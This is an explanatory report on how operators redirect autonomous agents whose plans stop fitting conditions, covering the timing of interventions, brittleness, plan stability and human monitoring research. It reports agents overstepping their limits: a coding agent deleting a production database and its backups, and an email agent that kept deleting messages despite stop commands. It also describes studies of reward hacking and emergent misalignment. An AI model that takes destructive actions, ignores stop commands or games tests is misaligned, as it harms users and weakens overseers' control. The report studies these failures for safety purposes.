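# Redirecting autonomous AI agents when operations depart from plan

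## What it means to direct an agent that is already at work

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents drive cars and delivery robots, steer spacecraft too distant for people to control in real time, and write and run software. The people responsible for them usually set a goal at the start and check on them occasionally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can approve every action once the chains of action grow long and complex. The difficulty comes when conditions differ from what the agent's plan allowed for and somebody has to redirect it while it is working.

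Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel across a town. Its plan, the sequence of actions it has computed for reaching its goal, takes it over a footbridge. A repair crew closed the bridge that morning, but the robot's map still shows it open. The closed bridge is an off-plan condition, a state of the world that the agent's plan, training or instructions did not allow for. The robot might replan, which means making a new plan during the mission because the old one no longer fits, and compute another route. It might wait at the barrier, if its designers made waiting a fallback behaviour, which is what an agent does when it cannot continue. Or it might find a gap in the barrier and drive on.

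The operator is the person responsible for the agent while it works. The robot's operator sits in an office across town, a car's operator is its driver, and a coding agent's operator is the software user. An intervention is anything the operator does to change the robot's course, such as sending it to the road bridge, telling it to wait, or switching it off. In a takeover, the operator takes direct control and drives the robot by hand.

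### Where an instruction can enter

The instructions an operator can usefully give the robot depend on how it picks its next action. Many agents pair a planner with an executor. The planner holds a model of the world, here a map that gives each street a weight (for example, its length plus a penalty for heavy traffic), and searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight. The executor carries out the actions in order, checks whether each one worked, and calls the planner again when one did not. The operator can change the destination, mark the bridge as closed, raise the weight of a busy road, or tell the executor to hold. The planner then computes a new route from the corrected inputs, and the operator can usually read that route before the robot drives it.

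In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Russell and colleagues describe a NASA planner of this type, which picks diversion airports and routes for aircraft in trouble. Operators could change the weight of each factor to match their priorities. They could also call "plays", preset plans that specify what the automation and the person will each do. The six dispatchers and pilots who tried it liked the adjustable weights, though they did not always understand what goal a play served.

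A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in the latest sensor readings and outputs the next action, such as a steering angle, many times a second. Its designers train it either on recordings of good driving or by trial and error with a score for success. It contains no route that an operator could read, and no entry for the bridge that an operator could delete. An operator can instruct it only through an input that the designers included, such as a target position or a command to turn left at the next junction. Without such an input, the operator has to override the policy's outputs, by braking through a separate controller or by taking over. Retraining might also work, but it would take too long to help the same day. Real robots often combine the two designs, with a planner choosing the streets and a learned policy steering, so an operator may have good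 control over where the robot goes but almost none over how it gets past a pram.

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly reads its context, a record of the task so far that includes instructions and earlier results, and chooses the next action. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the usual loop of reasoning, action and observation. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and writes again. In some versions, the model writes a whole plan first and revises it when a step fails.

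An operator's instruction enters this loop as more text in the context, beside the original request and everything the tools have returned since. It has no effect until the model next reads that context. An operator can therefore tell a language-model agent almost anything in ordinary words, but with less assurance than with a planner that the agent will follow them. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, whose users can redirect work in progress. Zhai and colleagues therefore overstate their complaint that all current designs treat a task as a transaction in which the user's part ends with the first request.

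### Observability, predictability and directability

Engineers had terms for these matters long before language models. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build observability and directability into automated agents from the beginning, so that users can see what an agent is doing and will do next, and can redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to step in. They were partly responding to the habit of blaming accidents on human error. In their view, many systems performed adequately only because people made up for uncommunicative machines.

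Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, used the term "predictability" for whether others can anticipate what an agent will do next. They started from human teamwork, in which each party agrees to cooperate, stays predictable to the others, accepts direction from them, and maintains shared knowledge. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital uses the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the usual expectations no longer hold. Automation of the time often gave no such warning. An aircraft's automation could compensate for ice on a wing without showing that it was doing so, until it neared the limit of its authority and the crew had to take over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues also noted that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable.

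In current usage, observability is how well an operator can tell what the agent is doing and what state it is in. Predictability is how well the operator can tell what the agent will do next, and directability is how readily the operator can change what it does while it is working. An agent can easily have one of these without the others. The robot's operator may see it clearly on video, standing at the barrier, but have no idea whether it will wait or look for a gap. A stop button gives the operator some directability, but not enough to get the parcel delivered.

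*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out all three as design requirements for robots that work with people. It counts warnings and suggestions as direction, along with commands, and calls for influence to run both ways. It also says that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) took over the three terms, citing Johnson and colleagues. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, named six barriers to trust in autonomous systems:

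- The machine senses and reasons differently from a person, so it may be working from different assumptions about the same scene.
- It lacks awareness of itself or its surroundings. It may not register, for instance, that it has left the conditions its designers assumed.
- Its observability, predictability, directability and auditability are low. (An auditable machine keeps a comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions, for use afterwards.)
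- People and machine do not understand each other's goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s the crew had one aim, such as staying on the approach path, while the flight computer was executing another, such as breaking off the landing.
- The interface slows communication when time is short.
- The machine learns, and so outgrows the tests that it passed before deployment.

This is the opinion of experts after a round of briefings, and the board did not measure what makes operators distrust machines. It forecast that observability and directability would arrive in the near term, and that mutual predictability might arrive only in the long term. The trade-off that Klein and colleagues noticed is one reason to think that ordering is right.

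Designers try to make agents more observable and predictable with a transparency interface, a display that shows an agent's plans, reasons, expectations or uncertainty to its operator. The display should give the operator situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) divides the display's contents into current plans, reasoning and predicted outcomes.

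Bengio and colleagues use a newer term, interruptibility, for much of what the older literature calls directability, but they require more: operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and also reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so.

### The time an intervention needs

An agent can be open to view and easy to direct, and the instruction can still come too late. The operator has to notice the off-plan condition, understand it, decide on an instruction and deliver it, and then the agent has to respond. An intervention prevents harm only if

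time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to deliver + time to take effect ≤ time until harm

where both clocks start when the agent meets the off-plan condition.

Suppose the robot drives through a gap in the barrier at 1 metre per second, and the repair crew has removed a section of the deck 90 metres further on. The time until harm is 90 seconds. The table gives invented durations, in seconds, for three attempts to save the robot.

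| Stage | Detour order, operator watching | Detour order, operator busy elsewhere | Stop order, operator busy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Understand | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Decide | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Deliver | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Take effect | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 100 | 70 |

An attentive operator can send the robot to the road bridge with 20 seconds to spare, but one who was looking at another robot gives the same order 10 seconds too late to save it. A plain stop succeeds despite the late start because the operator does not have to work out a route first. The operator can then plan one while the robot stands still. Designers can also increase the right-hand side, the time available. If they had made the robot halve its speed whenever its surroundings failed to match its map, it would have had 180 seconds, and all three attempts would have worked.

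The steps of an intervention vary in length, and an operator who misreads the situation has to go back and understand it again, so the probability of running out of time is more useful than a sum of fixed durations. Nuclear safety analysts already use this probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating human error that divides an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The NRC also funded a review of the method's technical basis, including ways to find the probability that an operator needs longer than the time available before undesired consequences occur. With an agent, part of the total time doesn't depend on the operator, such as the minutes a command takes to reach a rover on Mars.

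Some designers limit how long an agent waits for its operator to answer. Johnson and colleagues describe a system from Fong's 2001 thesis in which a robot asks its operator questions, such as "Can I drive through?", and decides for itself if no answer comes in time.

For software agents the right-hand side needs a closer look, because many wrong actions do no lasting damage. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

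- Some leave the world unchanged, like reading a file.
- Some have an exact inverse: the agent can delete a file it has just created.
- Some allow only compensation, as when a correction follows a mistaken email or a traveller pays a fee to cancel a ticket.
- Some allow nothing, such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data with no backup.

An instruction can rescue the task only if it arrives before the agent's first wrong action in the last class. A late instruction that meets this deadline still means lost work and perhaps fees. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a conflicting action in either of the last two classes, no better planner or model can remove the resulting loss. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it supports the sound advice to give agents tools whose effects they can undo and to put irreversible steps late.

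### No time to intervene, and interventions that fail

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of failure between people and agents. In "no timely intervention" (60 incidents), the failure is visible, but nobody has a meaningful chance to stop the action before it takes effect. In "intervention or handoff failure" (42 incidents), somebody recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent, override it or hand the task to a person, but the attempt does not restore human control. The researchers separated the two because the people involved could have done different things.

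In 2026 a coding agent on a routine task deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in about nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Nine seconds is hardly enough time to notice that something is wrong, let alone understand it and choose a response, so a clearer display or a faster stop button would probably have changed nothing. The measures that could have helped, such as requiring approval for any deletion or using credentials that do not permit one, must be in place before the agent starts.

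A director of alignment at Meta had time to intervene when an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw began deleting her email in bulk. She sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, but none of them halted it. She had to end the process at her computer, and by then more than 200 emails were gone. In the terms of the inequality, she noticed, understood and decided quickly enough, but her first commands never took effect, so acting faster would not have helped. Wang and colleagues find that in their other incidents, too, people who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct the agent. Bengio and colleagues accordingly want developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop.

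Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly, and in 453 of their incidents a person was involved in every contribution the system made, as in a conversation with a chatbot. Among incidents where the agent led the work, they count 54 with no timely intervention and 17 with failed intervention. They draw no inference from the relative sizes of these groups. The counts don't establish that lack of time is three times as common a problem, because the databases contain only publicly reported incidents, and successful stop commands rarely make the news.

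Two other kinds of failure in the taxonomy are close to the older terms. "Insufficient control" (81 incidents) is a lack of directability, meaning that users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. "Limited visibility" (38 incidents) means that users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. The taxonomy has no separate category for predictability. Like Christoffersen and Woods in 2002, Wang and colleagues treat the agent's next move as something for the user to see, which works only if the agent has already decided on that move and sticks to it.

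## Why an agent becomes hard to predict when its plan no longer fits

An operator can predict what an agent will do next by reading its plan, if it has one, or by remembering what it did in similar conditions. Once conditions are off-plan, the plan no longer describes what the agent will do, and nobody has much experience of how the agent behaves in situations its designers did not allow for. Planners, learned policies and language models work differently, so they become unpredictable in different ways.

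### Conditions missing from the agent's model

A delivery robot whose map wrongly shows a footbridge as open will keep heading for it, because it chooses the actions that would be right if the map were right. Engineers call this kind of failure brittleness, which Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system past the boundary of what it can handle. Woods calls the opposite quality graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond that boundary by drawing on new resources and responses, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty accident.

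A brittle agent is hard to predict because it fails without warning signs. If a robot slows down as rain gets heavier, its operator can extrapolate the trend, but a brittle robot may drive normally in light and heavy rain and then enter a flooded underpass without slowing. Woods adds that a system's limits can shift, and that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge of them realise, partly because workers adapt to fill the gaps. The evidence comes mostly from case studies of hospitals, armies and the space shuttle programme, so it supports a general expectation about AI agents but is little help in predicting any particular one. Brandt and colleagues also describe aircraft systems as often brittle.

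In slides for a seminar on misbehaving AI agents, Woods (2025) traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot detect whether its model of the world matches its actual situation, so its actions can look confident to an observer even after they have stopped making sense.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had a series of failures of this kind in 2026. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that workers could clear debris. A Waymo car approached the stopped line, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap,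 and the car returned to its place in the queue (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). The car had also driven briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the encounter, so they could influence the car only by putting their own cars in its way. A human driver would have understood that the patrol cars were there to keep everyone behind them. The software may have treated them as slow vehicles with usable space beside them, but the video isn't enough to establish that.

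Waymo has said more about the causes of its earlier construction-zone incidents. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger described a similar ride on Highway 101 that month: "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away."

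The filing gives two causes for the construction-zone entries, which may act separately or together. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software adds a penalty of 100 for passing close to a stopped lorry and 60 for crossing a line of cones. If the car has to do one or the other, it will cross the cones. An operator who has watched the car keep out of construction zones a hundred times, with no lorry nearby, will wrongly predict that it will keep out again.

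The two causes need different corrections. If the car has not recognised the zone, someone has to tell it that the zone exists. If it has recognised the zone but ranked it too low, telling it about the zone will not help, and someone has to change the ranking or forbid the manoeuvre. A remote operator watching on video as the car crossed the cones could not easily tell which correction it needed.

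Waymo's June software update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also said that cars entering these zones could now get more remote assistance. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

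California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo soon stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November it still had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure. This is sensible when nobody knows exactly where a brittle agent starts to fail, because it keeps the agent well away from the area where that boundary must lie.

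These figures don't show whether the June update made incidents rarer, because they don't include the number of freeway miles driven, but they do show that the update was not enough. Twelve of the 13 spring events happened on two days, 19 April and 18 May, and in November cars again went wrong in groups of three. These dates suggest that the episodes were not isolated, although Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure. The first car's behaviour was hard to foresee, but anyone who had noticed it could have expected the same from the second.

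Waymo says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The crash rate is good evidence for deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, but it is a poor guide to what a car will do at the next unfamiliar roadblock, because it averages over all driving, nearly all of it in conditions the software handles well.

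A gap in the agent's model can be subtle. Waymo's other November recall came after a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions and something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). People assume that an order to stop still applies while a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. Software has that assumption only if its designers build it in or its training supplies it. Some brittle agents fail by stopping rather than driving on, as Waymo cars did in a San Francisco blackout.

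### Small changes that produce a very different plan

An agent that does notice the off-plan condition may replan, and its operator then has to predict the new plan. This can be hard even when the planner is working correctly, because it compares whole routes, and two routes can have almost the same total weight without sharing a street. Suppose the delivery robot's route through the market has a weight of 1,000 and its route along the canal has a weight of 1,010. If a delivery van adds 20 to the weight of one market street, the market route rises to 1,020, and the robot turns round and crosses town to take the canal route.

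The whole plan changed even though the best achievable weight changed by 1 per cent. If the van then moves off, the robot may turn round again. An operator who knows the rule for choosing a route still can't predict the choice without knowing the total weights of both routes to within 1 per cent.

Researchers measure the size of such a change by plan distance, the number of actions removed from the old plan plus the number added in the new one. For an old plan P and a new plan Q, where P \ Q stands for the actions in P that are missing from Q,

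distance(P, Q) = |P \ Q| + |Q \ P|

Suppose an agent's plan is A-B-C-D-E-F, where each letter is an action, and action D becomes impossible. The agent can discard the plan and compute a new one, or repair the plan by changing only what it must.

| New plan | Actions removed | Actions added | Distance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh plan: A-B-G-H-F | C, D, E | G, H | 5 | 5 actions |
| Repaired plan: A-B-C-G-E-F | D | G | 2 | 6 actions |

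In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared repairing an existing plan with making a new one from scratch. They called the similarity of the new plan to the old one "stability" and argued that it was valuable in its own right. They adapted an existing planner, LPG, to start from the old plan when the world or the goal changed. The repaired plans stayed closer to the originals than plans made from scratch, and the planner produced them more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) builds on this result to compare newer repair methods for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones.

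Repairing a plan isn't always faster than making a new one. In the worst case, it takes as much computation, because the planner may have to undo almost everything before it finds a plan that works. Repair is faster in practice because most disruptions leave most of a plan usable.

Stability matters most when people have already checked the plan. If an operator has approved six actions and the agent replaces one, the operator only has to check the new action and can rely on the rest behaving roughly as expected. However, a repaired plan may be worse than a fresh one. In the table, the repair takes six actions and the fresh plan takes five, because the repair keeps C and E, which the fresh plan avoids.

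A designer can make this trade-off explicit by having the planner minimise

length + λ × distance

where λ (lambda) is the price of changing one action. The fresh plan then scores 5 + 5λ and the repair scores 6 + 2λ. The scores are equal when λ is one third. At any higher price the planner chooses the repair, and at any lower price it starts again. The right price depends on the mission. It should be high if a team of people has arranged its own work around the old plan, and close to zero if nobody has read it.

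Plan distance is a crude measure of how surprised an operator will be. It ignores order, so a plan that contains the same actions in reverse has a distance of zero. It also counts every action equally, although an airline dispatcher would care far more about a new landing site than a new radio frequency. Some planning researchers think an agent should preserve its commitments to others instead of the stability of its plan. On that view, a robot may change every street on its route as long as it still arrives at the promised time.

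A stable repair can also preserve a mistake in the original plan. If the footbridge is closed because the river is flooding, a repair that switches to the next crossing but keeps the rest of the route will take the robot along the riverbank. The operator would find this plan easier to predict than a new one, but would have more reason to reject it. Woods lists getting stuck in outdated approaches as one of three ways adaptive systems break down.

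### Skilled behaviour aimed at the wrong goal

A learned policy has no written plan, so its operator has to predict it from its past behaviour. But the same behaviour can fit several rules, and it may not be clear which one the policy follows until conditions change. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

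*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generated a great variety of levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Once the agent had learned to play well, the researchers moved the coin to other places. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skilfully.

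The training score had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but in every training level, an agent trying to reach the right-hand end would have collected the same reward. The score therefore could not favour either rule, and running right was probably easier to learn. When the researchers separated the two rules by placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent ignored the coin much less often.

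An operator would find this failure harder to notice than the collapse that Woods describes. A policy that starts crashing into obstacles is obviously in trouble, but the CoinRun agent would have looked competent until it passed the coin, and its good training record would have encouraged false confidence. More training levels of the same kind would have strengthened that record without revealing the problem.

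CoinRun is a small game, and its agent was a small network trained from scratch, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is in large models. Later experiments found a related problem in language models. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. This wider effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

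Both versions of the data contained equally flawed code, but the examples implied different things about the assistant. The model evidently learned something more general than how to write bad code. The experiment used data chosen to study this effect, so the 20 per cent figure does not estimate how ordinary models behave.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, came closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, including work on safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the bad behavior from spreading. How often the model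 cheated was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

These experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since changed both their training data and their methods. The difficulty remains, because more than one rule fits any finite set of training tasks. The most direct way to find out which rule an agent has learned is to test it in conditions that break the usual patterns, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin, but testers first have to think of the pattern to break.

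### Runs that differ and errors that build up

Even in ordinary conditions, a language-model agent can do different things on two attempts at the same task. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A single different token early on may lead the agent to open a different file. The contents of that file then enter the context, and every later choice depends on them.

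Always picking the most probable token does not fully remove the variation. In 2025 He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with the random choice switched off and received 80 different answers. The answers varied because of tiny differences in arithmetic, which depended on how many other requests the server was handling. The researchers removed the variation by rewriting the calculations, which made the model run slower. Even with this fix, an agent would get different results if a website or a database changed between runs.

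Long tasks give small errors many chances to matter. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the task needs all n steps to succeed, the probability of completing it is

pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step with probability p = 0.99 would complete about 37 per cent of tasks with n = 100 steps, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To complete 90 per cent of them, it would need to succeed at about 99.9 per cent of steps.

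This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one step does not change the chances at the next, and that every error is fatal. The second assumption does not hold for agents that check their work. If an agent makes errors at the same rate but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the probability of completing 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

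An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, because a language model reads them as part of its context and may continue in the same manner. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models histories with different proportions of errors. Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were less accurate at later steps when the history contained more errors, and larger models still showed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. An operator should therefore not assume that an agent is as reliable after a mistake as it was before.

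A similar formula applies to repeated runs. If an agent completes a task with probability p each time, the probability that it succeeds k times in a row is

pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the probability that all eight runs succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, if the runs are independent. An operator who gives an agent with a 90 per cent success rate the same job every day should therefore expect at least one failure in most eight-day periods.

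Two agents with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in predictability. The figure of 0.43 assumes that the runs are independent and that every task is equally hard. An agent could also average 90 per cent by always completing nine tasks out of ten and never completing the tenth. It would then complete 90 per cent of its tasks eight times in a row. This second agent is much easier for an operator to work with, because after a few attempts it is clear which job to give to somebody else.

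Researchers have begun to measure this separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. It scored the agents on consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, safety, and "predictability", which mainly meant whether an agent's confidence matched its actual success. That is narrower than an operator's ability to tell what the agent will do next. Reliability had improved only slightly across generations of models, despite large gains in capability.

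Another 2026 study looked at how models fail, and found that their errors often follow no fixed pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

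Incoherence runs from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors scatter evenly around the right answer. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were not consistently more coherent and were sometimes less so.

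Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a better model may make far fewer mistakes while a larger proportion of those that remain are erratic. Users benefit on most days, but an operator can learn less from past failures about the next one. Averaging many attempts reduces variance, and this was found to work for answers to questions. It is much less useful when an agent's first attempt has already done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

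### Whether more capable agents are easier to predict

More capable agents recover from surprises better, so agents on long tasks are not necessarily unpredictable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, found that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months. The paper attributed the increase mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

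Modest improvements in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. If the steps are independent, an agent that fails at 1 per cent of them has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. If it fails at 0.1 per cent, it has an even chance of completing about 693. An agent that can correct some of its errors can go further still. Agents have been getting better at this, and sceptics leave it out when they compound today's error rate over a long task and conclude that the task is impossible.

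The argument is strong for results but weaker for the actions in between. A simple robot at a closed bridge can only wait, and its operator knows that it will. A more capable one could take another bridge, ask a passer-by, hand the parcel to another robot, or go through a gap in the barrier. It is more likely to deliver the parcel, which makes it more predictable to someone who cares only about the delivery, but anyone who has to keep it off the damaged bridge has more possible actions to anticipate. Klein and colleagues noticed this trade-off in 2004.

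Capability can also help with the second problem if the agent uses it to recognise that conditions have changed, keep to the limits it was given, and tell its operator what it intends to do. Success rates on long tasks do not measure any of this. An agent that worked around an obstacle without telling its operator would receive the same score as one that reported the obstacle first and gave the operator a chance to object.

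## How people and agents notice that the plan has failed

Someone has to notice that something has gone wrong before anyone can correct the agent. If the agent reports the obstacle, the operator only has to read the message. Otherwise the operator has to spot the problem while watching the agent work, which people are not good at.

### Why supervisors notice late

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used process plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why monitoring automation is difficult. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then leave the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down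 numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also watch less closely once a system has worked well for a long time, which seems reasonable as long as conditions stay the same. If a delivery robot needs help on one trip in 500, an operator who checks every trip finds nothing on the other 499 and will probably start spending that time on something else.

Someone who isn't doing the task also loses situation awareness. A person controlling a plant by hand knows its current state and what should happen next. Building this understanding takes time, and Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over control to develop it. An operator who has only been watching may not realise that a reading is odd.

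Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as in Klein and colleagues' example of ice on a wing. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", with alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly. But somebody then has to notice when an alarm is broken, and too many flashing lights confuse people. The dispatchers and pilots in Brandt and colleagues' flight-following trial liked its alerts but thought there were too many.

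Bainbridge points out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. A user watching a coding agent edit 40 files in a few minutes is in this position.

### The out-of-the-loop problem in experiments

People who have been supervising an automated task are poorly placed to take it over when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialist knowledge, helped participants to varying degrees and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the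 amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, telling supervisors to pay more attention will not help much.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues concluded from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. They defended the claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more of a task, and when it moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out.

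The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by each outcome, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. If C pairs of conditions come in the same order in both rankings and D pairs come in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Tau is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
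|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The experiment by Endsley and Kiris was among the stronger ones, with a tau of −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer can't use the table to estimate how many seconds a supervisor will lose.

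The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that helped choose the action. Tau for performance after a failure was −0.90 in this group, though only some of the six measured that performance. An AI agent chooses and carries out its actions, so it is at the far end of this scale.

### Whether the pattern holds for professionals

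Most of these experiments used students doing simplified tasks. In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the few with other participants, such as air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military personnel, and questioned whether the conclusion applied to them. They reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019).

Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Software guided them through operating procedures at one of four degrees of automation, starting from fully manual. During a test of 16 pilot valves, one failed and left a pressure relief valve stuck open, which the crew was supposed to block by closing a second valve. Later disturbances made the same fault matter again. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The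 degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the fault.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The automation had not failed. A valve in the plant had, and software that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The crews had rated how important various readings were, which is different from knowing what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing that it is open.
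- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation.

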